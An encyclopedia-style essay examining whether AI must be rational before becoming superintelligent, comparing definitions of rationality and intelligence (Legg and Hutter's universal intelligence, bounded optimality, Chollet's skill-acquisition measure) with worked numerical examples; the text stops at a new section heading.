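# Rationality before intelligence: whether AI must be made rational first, and how instrumental rationality relates to general intelligence

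## The question and its terms

Rationality before intelligence is the position that an artificial intelligence (AI) system should reason reliably before it becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Its defenders fear that a system that is very good at solving problems but reasons poorly would deceive itself and act on its mistaken beliefs. The position assumes that intelligence and rationality differ. The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke distinguishes them in his recorded lecture *What AI Can Never Be*, where he discusses self-deception and self-correction as matters of rationality. According to the summary at Play Podcasts, he grants that large language models (systems such as ChatGPT) have forms of generalized intelligence but finds that they do not care, and he considers caring about how one cares to be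 the core of rationality.

Other writers define intelligence in a way that doesn't allow it to be separated from rationality. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", so an agent that habitually chose bad means to its goals would score badly. A third view is that rationality will follow from capability without special effort. Krueger (2019) named this expectation in *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, though he doubts the strong form of it, and by "rational" he means something close to "choosing actions for their consequences". How much these camps disagree depends a good deal on what each means by "rational", "intelligent" and "before".

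### Rationality about beliefs, means and ends

Epistemic rationality is forming and revising beliefs as the evidence warrants. Its rules come from logic and probability theory. *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*, an essay written as a preface to the problem of machine superintelligence, describes the aim as an accurate mental map of the world. However, a warranted belief can still be false. For example, a traveller who relies on a reputable map with a misprint holds a false belief but has made no error of reasoning.

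Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, given one's beliefs. An end is whatever the agent is trying to bring about, and a final goal is an end the agent wants for its own sake. A person may want a salary to pay rent, and want to pay rent to keep a home; the final goal is the last end in that chain. A means is anything the agent can do that helps bring about an end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) includes among means causes (flicking a switch to light a room), parts (playing one bar of a sonata to play the whole) and preconditions (registering for a conference to attend it). An action that only has a chance of helping is also a means.

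The philosopher Jonathan Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking, for whom it would be rational to stop buying cigarettes. Suppose she has judged the medical evidence correctly and knows she will not stop smoking while she keeps buying cigarettes, but still buys a packet every morning. She has epistemic rationality but lacks instrumental rationality. The opposite case is a driver who wants to reach Memphis and stays on the 95 northbound because he believes, despite every road sign, that it will take him there. He is epistemically irrational but not instrumentally irrational, because his choice of road fits his belief.

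On a formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports as widely agreed, a person is instrumentally incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska but doesn't intend to fly is not incoherent if she thinks she can go by ship. Nor is a new doctoral student who has not yet formed the intention to file her final paperwork, since she can trust herself to form it when the time comes. The philosopher John Broome gives a clear example of incoherence. A hotel guest wants to live and knows that the building is on fire and that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him.

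This standard requires only coherence, meaning consistency among an agent's preferences, beliefs and choices. A man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin meets the standard when he mixes the petrol with tonic. Philosophers who tie reasons to the actual facts say he had no reason to mix that drink, but that is a separate question. An agent can therefore be instrumentally rational in the coherence sense and fail at everything it tries. Instrumental rationality in this sense differs from intelligence as Legg and Hutter define it, because their definition concerns success.

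The classic source for the idea that reason deals only with means is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that a passion, his word for desires and emotions, does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false and therefore cannot conflict with reason. In his view, even preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger is not contrary to reason. He allowed that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when the person misjudges causes and effects and chooses "means insufficient for the design'd end". Even in these cases, he thought the fault lies in the judgment rather than the passion.

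The view that practical rationality is entirely instrumental was once common. Philosophers often attribute it to Hume, as *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* remarks, but he may not have held it. If every error is an error of belief, then nobody's choice of means is ever irrational, and some interpreters conclude that Hume was a sceptic about practical reason. On this reading, the hotel guest is a problem for Hume, because the guest has no false beliefs and is plainly irrational.

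Rationality about ends is the disputed idea that final goals themselves can be rational or irrational. Much of its vocabulary goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished two types of social action in *Economy and Society*. In instrumentally rational action (*zweckrational*), a person uses expectations about objects and other people as means to calculated ends. In value-rational action (*wertrational*), a person acts because he consciously believes the act is valuable for its own sake, whatever its prospects of success. Weber was classifying conduct and did not claim that reason can justify a value, but his distinction left later writers with the question of whether anything rational can be said about values.

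The economist Amartya Sen described a man who is cutting off his toes with a blunt knife, and an adviser who recommends a sharper one. Anyone who thinks this advice is a failure of reason, and not just of kindness, seems to accept that at least some ends can be judged rational or irrational. A defender of the instrumental view can reply that the man presumably wants other things, such as walking without pain, and that the adviser has overlooked most of his goals, which the amputation frustrates. This reply works for ordinary people, whose desires are many and mixed, but not for an agent with no conflicting desires. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, concerns agents of this kind.

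### Expected utility

Decision theory gives instrumental rationality a numerical form. The expected utility of an option is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up. In symbols, for an act *A* with possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*o* given *A*) × U(*o*)

Here U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it, and P is the probability that the act leads to *o*. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry while carrying the umbrella is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry without it is worth 10.

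| Act | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

She should take it. This decision depends on how much better one outcome is than another, as well as on their order. Suppose instead that being dry and encumbered is worth 4, being wet 2, and being dry and free 8. The order of the three outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has one of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it at home.

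The probabilities in this example are beliefs, and their quality is a matter of epistemic rationality. If a walker with the first set of utilities talks himself into believing that the chance of rain is 0.3, he will value leaving the umbrella at 0.7 × 10 = 7 and leave it. His arithmetic is correct, but he will get soaked more often than he expects. The utilities represent the agent's preferences, which the theory does not evaluate. These preferences can be unselfish, as when a parent would die for a child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls the standard account a minimal one that sets aside the more substantial questions of which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable.

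Expected utility is a theory of how people should choose, so its poor record at predicting how they do choose does not by itself refute it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), an entry on the theory's rivals, describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four standing challenges to it: infinite or unbounded values, goods that resist comparison, probabilities too vague for a single number, and aversion to risk.

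Many AI researchers go further and treat maximizing utility as the whole of rationality, and rationality as a stand-in for intelligence, which is harder to work with. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) documents this habit and objects that if maximizing utility is both what makes an agent rational and the standard of good conduct, then nobody can act rationally but unethically. This objection depends on treating utility as a moral standard, so someone who uses a utility function only to describe how one agent ranks outcomes can keep rationality and ethics separate. The paper's other objection is harder to answer. In ordinary use, "rational" has to do with having and giving reasons, and an agent can have consistent preferences without doing either.

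### Three senses of "intelligence"

In one sense, intelligence is the ability that intelligence tests measure. The French psychologist Alfred Binet built the first modern test in 1905 from thirty short tasks, such as counting coins and defining words. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, and the psychologist Charles Spearman called this correlation the *g*-factor, for general intelligence. Test scores are stable and predict academic performance well. But an IQ score compares a person with other people, on a scale with an average set at 100. Legg and Hutter point out that such a scale suits machines badly, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude.

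A second sense of intelligence is skill in reaching goals. Legg and Hutter adopt this sense and express it mathematically. They drew it from ten definitions by psychologists, including Robert Sternberg's, which describes intelligence as skill in attaining whatever one wants in life within one's own culture. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) places their wording among the many definitions that relate intelligence broadly to performance in decision making. In this sense, intelligence is an effect that reasoning, planning and learning may produce in humans, but a system that reached its goals just as well by quite different means would count as equally intelligent.

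The word can also refer to breadth. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticizes the usual scheme, in which "narrow" AI succeeds at a small range of tasks, artificial general intelligence responds flexibly across a wide range at about the human level, and superintelligence exceeds humans in practically all domains. General intelligence in this sense is cognitive ability across many kinds of task. It differs from Spearman's *g*, which describes how scores vary together in a human population. A single machine could have great breadth whether or not its abilities vary together.

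How intelligence relates to rationality depends on what "intelligence" means. Krueger writes that people generally consider intelligence, "as in IQ/g", to be only loosely correlated with rationality, and he suspects that machine-learning systems grow more intelligent with more data and computing power without necessarily growing more rational. If intelligence means the ability that tests measure, his suspicion is an empirical conjecture, and the psychologist Keith Stanovich has studied the human side of it. If it means skill in reaching goals, the suspicion is close to a contradiction, because a system that got no better at choosing how to reach its goals would have to owe all its new success to something else, such as better information or faster execution. If it means breadth of ability, the question is open again, because a system might handle law, chemistry and programming well and still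 hold on to a refuted belief in each.

David Wechsler, whose IQ tests became the standard, shows how easily the senses of "intelligence" are confused. He defined intelligence as a global concept that includes the ability to "think rationally", so by his definition rationality is part of intelligence. But a test made up of vocabulary, arithmetic and picture completion does not necessarily measure rationality.

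### Three readings of "before"

The claim that an AI must be rational before it is superintelligent can be read in three ways, and each can hold while another fails. It may be about time, meaning that the system reasons reliably at some date or stage of training and surpasses humans only later. It may be about a logical precondition, meaning that nothing could count as superintelligent without being rational. Or it may be advice that researchers should put money and people into making systems rational ahead of making them more capable.

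If intelligence is skill in reaching goals, and choosing means well is an indispensable part of that skill, then rationality is a precondition for intelligence by definition. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* argues similarly that, if rationality is a necessary component of intelligence, mechanizing human-level intelligence will require re-creating rationality in a machine. It does not follow that rationality must come first, since both may arrive in the same stretch of training. This is the firmest version of the precondition, but it also removes much of the reason to prioritize work on rationality, because any laboratory that built a superintelligence would have built instrumental rationality along the way.

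The pattern reverses if intelligence means the ability that tests measure. If a system could outscore every human and still fool itself about its own plans, rationality is not a precondition for that kind of intelligence. But the advice to make AI rational first would then have a purpose, because more capability alone would not correct the fault. Supporting that advice would still require showing that researchers know how to make a system more rational, that the benefits of doing so outweigh the drawbacks, and that the more rational system would be safer.

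Krueger raises a possibility that mixes the readings. He suggests that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but that there may be limits self-improvement cannot cross. He compares this to counting, where repeatedly adding one never takes a finite number to infinity, and an agent may have to start beyond such a limit to get beyond it. If he is right, an agent must be sufficiently rational from the start, which is a claim about cause and time, not the meaning of words. But this is a precondition for becoming more rational, not more intelligent, and a system that started below the limit might still gain capability.

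## Intelligence defined as rational action

Whether intelligence, defined as skill in reaching goals, is the same as rationality depends on the details of the definition. Legg and Hutter gave an unusually exact version by turning their one-sentence definition in terms of goals and environments into a formula.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns sending each other signals. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what earns reward, so the task can be a game, a puzzle or an exam. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a machine may not understand instructions. Animal trainers give rats food for the same reason.

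In one of their examples, the environment tosses two 50-cent coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased towards heads, guessing two is better, and an intelligent agent will notice the bias after some rounds and change its guess. The agent does well by revising its beliefs in light of the evidence and then choosing the best action given those beliefs.

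Universal intelligence, the measure that Legg and Hutter propose, adds up an agent's performance over every environment of this kind:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of the agent π |
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
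| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any such history |
| E | The set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, a number between 0 and 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer |
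| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit of complexity |

The cap on total reward addresses the problem of how to weigh early rewards against later ones. An agent that quickly settles for a reward of 0.9 a round will be ahead, after 100 rounds, of an agent that spends 80 rounds exploring and then gets 1.0 a round, but it will be behind after 1,000 rounds. The usual solution is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but any rate also fixes how far ahead the agent looks, and a horizon of five moves is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a rate by admitting only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so any preference for early or late reward is already reflected in the size of the rewards.

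The weights are needed because a finite total cannot be divided equally among infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They point out that intelligence tests rely on the same principle. A person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces these four numbers and continues with 58.

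Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 2 bits and therefore weights of 1/2 and 1/4. A specialist performs perfectly in the first and fails completely in the second, while a generalist performs fairly well in both.

| Agent | Environment A (weight 1/2) | Environment B (weight 1/4) | Universal intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1 | 0 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.5 |
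| Generalist | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1/2 × 0.7 + 1/4 × 0.7 = 0.525 |

The generalist scores slightly higher. Over the full range of environments, a specialist usually does far worse than this. IBM's Deep Blue played chess superbly but could do nothing else, and chess is a single, fairly complex environment, so it has a small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

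The ranking also depends on the reference computer used to measure complexity. Suppose a different reference computer needs 3 bits to describe environment B, which reduces the environment's weight to 1/8. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist now scores 0.35 + 0.0875 = 0.4375 and drops behind. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference computer can change the relative intelligence of agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers, but concede that nobody has found an elegant solution.

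*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* supports the link between intelligence and performance in decision making but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify giving simpler environments more weight. The weights work like beliefs about which environments an agent is likely to meet, so someone who thinks those beliefs are unjustified has no reason to accept the resulting scores as measurements of intelligence.

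### The most intelligent agent possible

Legg and Hutter informally define intelligence in terms of success, but they do not count luck as intelligence. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers yes gets the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible player will be answering yes. The player doesn't know that the questioner plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A dim player who has missed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider yes the intelligent answer, because it was most likely to succeed given what the player knew.

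Universal intelligence is close to rationality because both depend on what an agent had reason to believe. The measure averages an agent's performance over many environments, which reduces the effect of luck, and gives more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. A world in which a simple pattern continues generally has a shorter description than one in which it continues twelve times and then following it kills the player, so agents that follow the pattern do better on average.

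Planning also raises an agent's score. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward each round, or climb it for no reward and then collect a much larger reward on the way down. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, while one that looks two rounds ahead climbs. Each such improvement makes the agent better at choosing means and raises its universal intelligence.

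Hutter had earlier defined AIXI, the agent that achieves the highest possible score. AIXI starts by giving each environment a probability, with simpler environments getting higher ones. After every signal, it raises the probability of the environments in which that signal was likely and lowers the probability of the others. It then considers every possible future, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Updating the probabilities this way is ideal epistemic rationality, and choosing the action this way is ideal instrumental rationality. The most intelligent agent in Legg and Hutter's sense is therefore a perfectly rational agent with a particular set of starting beliefs.

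Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for any agent, because no program can compute K, the length of the shortest program that describes an environment, for every environment. Finding that program would require running all the shorter candidates to see what they produce. Some of them would run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. A search can keep finding shorter descriptions, but in general it can't establish that none shorter exists. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can approach the true value but not compute it exactly.

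Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a fault in the definition. They compare the definition to that of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but statisticians can still run many useful tests. If they instead defined randomness as passing a particular list of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. A tester could similarly estimate an agent's intelligence by generating random programs that describe environments, running the agent in each, and weighting its results by the length of the program. The estimate's error would depend on the sample.

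### Bounded rationality

Legg and Hutter deliberately leave limits on computing resources out of their definition because they consider it "either superfluous, or wrong" to mention them. If the limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition does not need to mention them. If a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting extremely powerful machines were intelligent. Nor would anyone call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. Legg and Hutter treat efficiency as a separate and important goal of AI research.

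Their framework also does not penalize delay, since the agent and the environment take turns and the environment does not change until the agent acts. Real environments keep changing while an agent decides. An essay on the website Edge gives the example of pulling a pedestrian out of the path of a car, a decision that is worth little if it takes more than a few seconds. The essay concludes that a standard of rationality for real agents must account for both the quality of a choice and the time it takes.

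The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon had made a similar complaint about economics in 1955. Economists assumed a chooser who knew every option, foresaw every consequence and could solve any resulting optimization problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes Simon's proposal to replace this chooser with a kind of rational behaviour compatible with the information and computing capacities "actually possessed by organisms". Bounded rationality is rationality for agents with limited time, information and computing power.

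Simon's best-known example is satisficing, which means searching until one finds an option that is good enough. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates it with someone booking a hotel room for a conference. She wants a room that costs less than $150, is within five miles, has at least three stars and offers a continental breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she would turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and might then book a barely acceptable one for $149.

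Limits on thinking are also a problem for expected utility theory, which in its standard form assumes that an agent knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. The statistician Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to calculate it to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. He suspected that accounting for the cost of calculation within the theory would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

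One could argue that perfect rationality is still the right ideal and that people fall short of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* contrasts theories that dismiss human limitations as irrelevant to the ideal with theories that try to accommodate them, and discusses the principle that "ought implies can". If nobody can calculate the digit in time, it seems wrong to blame anyone for failing. An engineer has a more practical reason to accommodate the limits, because a standard that no program can meet does not help her choose between the programs she could write.

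### Four notions of rationality

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian distinguish four properties that AI researchers might try to build into a system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, returned to them in his 1997 paper *Rationality and Intelligence*.

A perfectly rational agent acts at every instant to maximize its expected utility, given the information it has acquired. Expected utility depends on the agent's own beliefs, so the agent does not need to know everything. But it must choose without delay, and because computing a choice takes time, no perfectly rational agent exists except in trivial environments.

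An agent has calculative rationality if it eventually returns the choice that would have been rational when it began deliberating. According to Russell and Subramanian, AI research has traditionally studied this kind of rationality, but it has little practical value. A calculatively rational chess program will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

Metalevel rationality means choosing the best combination of computation and action for each decision. The mathematician I. J. Good called it "type II" rationality and described it as maximizing expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. A metalevel rational chess program would examine only the lines of play worth the time. But working out which lines are worth examining also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

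Bounded optimality is the property of a program that does at least as well as any other program its machine could run. Russell and Subramanian shift the question from which action or computation is best to which program is best, because a designer controls only the program. In symbols:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l in L(M)

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs that M can run, and E is the environment or class of environments. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility when M runs program l in E, with every delay included. "Argmax" means the program with the highest value, which is l*. Perfect rationality would instead require maximizing over every rule for turning observations into actions, including rules that no machine could apply in time.

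An invented example shows how the notions differ. Three programs solve the same problem, and each second of delay subtracts 1 point. Their answers are worth 100, 92 and 80 points, and on an ordinary machine the programs take 20, 5 and 1 seconds respectively.

| Program | Value of answer | Net on ordinary machine | Net on machine five times slower | Net on machine five times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
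| Thorough | 100 | 100 − 20 = 80 | 100 − 100 = 0 | 100 − 4 = 96 |
| Moderate | 92 | 92 − 5 = 87 | 92 − 25 = 67 | 92 − 1 = 91 |
| Quick | 80 | 80 − 1 = 79 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 80 − 0.2 = 79.8 |

A perfectly rational agent would give the 100-point answer at once and net 100, which none of these programs can do. If the 100-point answer is the best possible, the thorough program is calculatively rational on all three machines, even on the slow one, where it nets nothing. Under bounded optimality, the rational program depends on the machine. Among these three, it is the quick program on the slow machine, the moderate program on the ordinary one and the thorough program on the fast one.

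The example also shows what is wrong with metalevel rationality. Suppose the ordinary machine first spent ten seconds working out which program to run. It would correctly pick the moderate program and net 87 − 10 = 77, less than it would get by running any of the three immediately. It would have avoided this loss if its designer had installed the moderate program in advance.

The best program also depends on the environment. In the interview *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes the bounded-optimal program as the best one for a given machine and a given class of environments, where the machine can do only a certain amount of computation "before the world changes". If each second of delay took 10 points off the score, the quick program would be best even on the ordinary machine, with 70 points against 42 for the moderate program.

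Computational limits can even change how agents ought to treat one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If they play a known number of rounds, perfect reasoners will betray each other throughout, because betrayal is best in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Abraham Neyman showing that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a simple machine with few enough internal states.

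Bounded optimality is hard to achieve because it requires finding the best program among all those a machine can run. Russell and Subramanian proved that they could find this program for a simple class of machines, using an automated mail-sorting facility as an example. For harder cases they defined a weaker property, asymptotic bounded optimality. Roughly, a program has this property if running it on a machine faster by some fixed factor would make up for its shortcomings on all sufficiently complex problems. No comparable proof exists for a system like a large language model.

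### Deciding how long to decide

Any theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking faces a regress. Thorstad introduces it with a person who is deciding how much to save for retirement this year. She could deliberate about the amount in various ways, so she also has to choose how to deliberate. She could think about that choice too, which creates a third problem, and so on without end. Each step seems to improve the description of her situation for the same reason as the one before. Yet after a few steps, the description no longer resembles any problem that a person with limited time faces.

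The regress threatens to leave such a person with no rational option, since every choice seems to depend on a higher-level one. Some theorists answer it by proving that the hierarchy of problems converges to a limit. Others prove that from some level upwards, further deliberation always leads to the same act. Both groups then call an act rational if it comes from a rational procedure. This follows Simon, who held that behaviour is procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation.

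Thorstad objects that this gives a method and the choice it produces the same verdict, when they should be judged separately. Satisficing may be a sensible way to look for a hotel and still lead a traveller to pass over the room she has most reason to book. If her booking must be rational because her method was, nobody can say what went wrong. The economist Frank Knight drew the opposite conclusion in 1921, holding that when deliberation isn't worth the time and effort, "the rational thing to do is to be irrational". Thorstad considers this uncomfortably close to paradox.

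His own answer, which he calls level separation, is to assess the act, the deliberation and the thinking about how to deliberate separately. The traveller searched rationally but booked the wrong room, and these two verdicts do not conflict. The regress is then much less of a problem, because whether $3,000 is the right amount to save can have an answer even if nobody has settled whether an afternoon is too long to spend on the question. The drawback is that such a theory no longer gives a single overall verdict on whether someone behaved rationally, which many people want from a theory of rationality.

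The definition of bounded optimality avoids the regress in a different way. Whether a program outperforms the others its machine could run doesn't depend on anyone working it out, so the standard is well defined without any deliberation about deliberation. But the designer searching for the program also has limited time and must decide when to stop, so the regress is still a practical problem for her.

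Rationality can be judged at separate levels, so a proposal to make AI rational first has to specify whether it means good answers, a good method of reaching them, or a good method of choosing methods. For example, a system may have the best program its hardware allows and still give answers that it had strong reasons to reject.

### Costs and environments

Resource-rational analysis applies the idea of bounded optimality to the human mind. The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who developed it, begin by identifying the problem that some mental process solves. They then list the methods the mind could plausibly use and calculate which one best balances the quality of its results against the time and effort it takes. If people's behaviour does not match that method, they revise their assumptions and try again. An apparent bias may turn out to be a good use of limited time. For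 example, someone who estimates a quantity by adjusting an initial guess will stop too close to that guess, but further adjustment might improve accuracy too little to justify the extra time.

If researchers can freely revise the assumed costs, they can probably find costs that make almost any behaviour optimal. The analysis is therefore informative only when they measure the costs independently, or when a model that fits one task also predicts behaviour in another.

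The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues judge decision methods by how well they fit the environment, an approach they call ecological rationality. One method they study is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might first ask whether either is a national capital, then whether either has an international airport, and stop at the first question that distinguishes them, ignoring everything else she knows. The method works well when one clue is much more reliable than the rest and badly when many weak clues matter equally.

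Gigerenzer also makes the more surprising claim that simple rules can be more accurate than complex ones, as well as requiring less computation. Thorstad cites these "less-is-more" effects as one reason rational people use simple rules. A complex rule with many adjustable weights will fit chance patterns in a small sample that will not recur. A simple rule misses some real patterns but is less affected by noise. This matters most in large worlds, where nobody can list all the possible states in advance.

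Extra computing power may therefore bring no improvement. In the example of the three programs, the thorough program always gave the best answer, and its only drawback was the delay. Under less-is-more conditions, the quick program might give the best answer even if computing took no time. Bounded optimality can accommodate this, because the quick program would then be the best one for that environment. The disagreement is more about how to find good methods. Resource-rational analysts calculate the best method from an explicit model of the problem, whereas Gigerenzer studies which simple rules succeed in which environments, partly because an explicit model may be wrong.

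### Whether "rational first" still means anything

Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system becomes more intelligent when it gets better at choosing means to its goals across a wide range of environments. The advice to make it rational first and intelligent later is therefore empty. If someone insists that a system could be fully rational in this sense while its intelligence was still low, the advice is incoherent, because the same quantity would have to be both high and low. Much the same applies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's use of "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning.

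This result does not hold if rationality means only coherence. An agent that starts out nearly certain that every pattern is about to break will score badly in simple environments for a long time, even if it revises its beliefs and chooses its actions consistently. Such an agent is coherent but unintelligent, and replacing its starting beliefs with better ones could later make it more intelligent. But this kind of coherence would not reassure people who fear a self-deceiving superintelligence.

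Under bounded optimality, whether rationality can come before intelligence depends on how one relates the two. Russell and Subramanian suggest that AI can usefully be characterized as the study of bounded optimality. If a system's intelligence is the optimality of its program, the claim that AI must be made rational first is again empty, because rationality and intelligence are the same thing. But if one uses bounded optimality as the standard of rationality and measures intelligence by what a system achieves, a small system could be rational first and become more capable later, with better hardware.

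But the system might not stay rational. The moderate program was the rational choice on the ordinary machine. On a machine five times faster, it nets 91 instead of 87, so the system is more capable, but the moderate program is no longer optimal because the thorough one would net 96. Designers have to look for the rational program again whenever they enlarge a system or move it to a new environment, where a rule that suited the old one may fail. Making a weak system rational might still teach its designers how to find good programs, but it wouldn't make the later system rational.

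A more basic objection is that intelligence isn't rational action at all. In the student philosophy thesis *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, Guan points out that good performance often occurs without intelligence. A student may solve a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure, and a homeowner may make a fortune because prices in the neighbourhood happen to rise. Legg and Hutter can answer the homeowner example, because such luck would not recur across many environments. The student example is harder for them to answer. She will fail when the problems change, but a machine with enough procedures might not, and Legg and Hutter say explicitly that they do not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside.

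Guan also considers the weaker position that instrumental rationality is the ultimate goal of AI research and intelligence emerges as a by-product. This version of "rational first" has real content because it is a prediction about what will happen if engineers aim only at performance. Guan rejects it, arguing that researchers have to aim at intelligence explicitly to develop the features it needs. No definition can settle whether that is true, because it is a question about engineering.

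### Definitions that keep the two apart

The AI researcher François Chollet, in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system is more intelligent the less prior knowledge and experience it needs to gain skill over a range of tasks, and tasks count for more when they differ more from what the system has already met. If two programs play a new card game equally well, but one learned it from fifty games and the other from five million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

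Legg and Hutter's measure also favours fast learners, since an agent that learns slowly misses rewards along the way. But it ignores how an agent got its abilities. An agent whose designer had built in the right policies for many environments would score as well as one that had worked them out for itself, though Chollet would credit the designer for the first agent's abilities.

His definition allows rationality and intelligence to exist without each other. A mail-sorting machine with a fixed, perfectly optimized program is bounded-optimal for its task but acquires no new skills. A gifted chess student who masters an opening in a week acquires skill efficiently, but she uses it irrationally if she wants above all to win and keeps playing spectacular sacrifices she knows are unsound. Making AI rational first and intelligent later is therefore a coherent plan on this definition, and so is the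 reverse. Intelligence is easier to separate from instrumental rationality than from epistemic rationality, because anyone who learns a game from fifty examples must be drawing good conclusions from scanty evidence, which is a large part of epistemic rationality.

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, by the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, stays closer to Legg and Hutter. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and general intelligence as the capacity to do so across a broad range of goals and environments. But they reject measuring it on a single scale, because there are very many kinds of goal and environment and they see no way to weight them that isn't arbitrary. If one model gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score. The specialist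 and the generalist, who changed places when one weight fell from 1/4 to 1/8, are a small example of this problem.

They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman ability in some areas, subhuman performance in others, and sometimes both brilliant insight and surprising errors in the same area. An image classifier may work reliably under a huge range of conditions and still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think such a mistake shows a lack of general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that humans lack it. They also think a high IQ test score is no evidence that a machine has the broad abilities such a score may indicate in a person.

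If they are right, a system does not become more intelligent than humans at a single moment, so "before" does not refer to a single date. Choosing means well is still linked to reaching goals, but the link holds separately for each kind of goal and environment. A system might choose means very well in chemistry and poorly in managing its own budget. The demand for rationality first then becomes several narrower demands, some of which are neither empty nor incoherent. For example, a developer could require that a system reliably notice errors in its own plans before it becomes superhuman at breaking into computer networks. A strange intelligence could easily have the second ability without the first.

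## Intelligence and rationality in people

Psychologists have found a similar unevenness in people, who can do very well on intelligence tests and still reason badly about money, medicine or politics. Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto and his colleagues Richard West and Maggie Toplak did much of this research. They define intelligence as the ability that intelligence tests measure, and rationality as both epistemic and instrumental rationality, which they test with puzzles and choices. These definitions leave open how closely the two are correlated, so researchers have to measure it. Vervaeke uses these results in his arguments about AI.

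### Three minds

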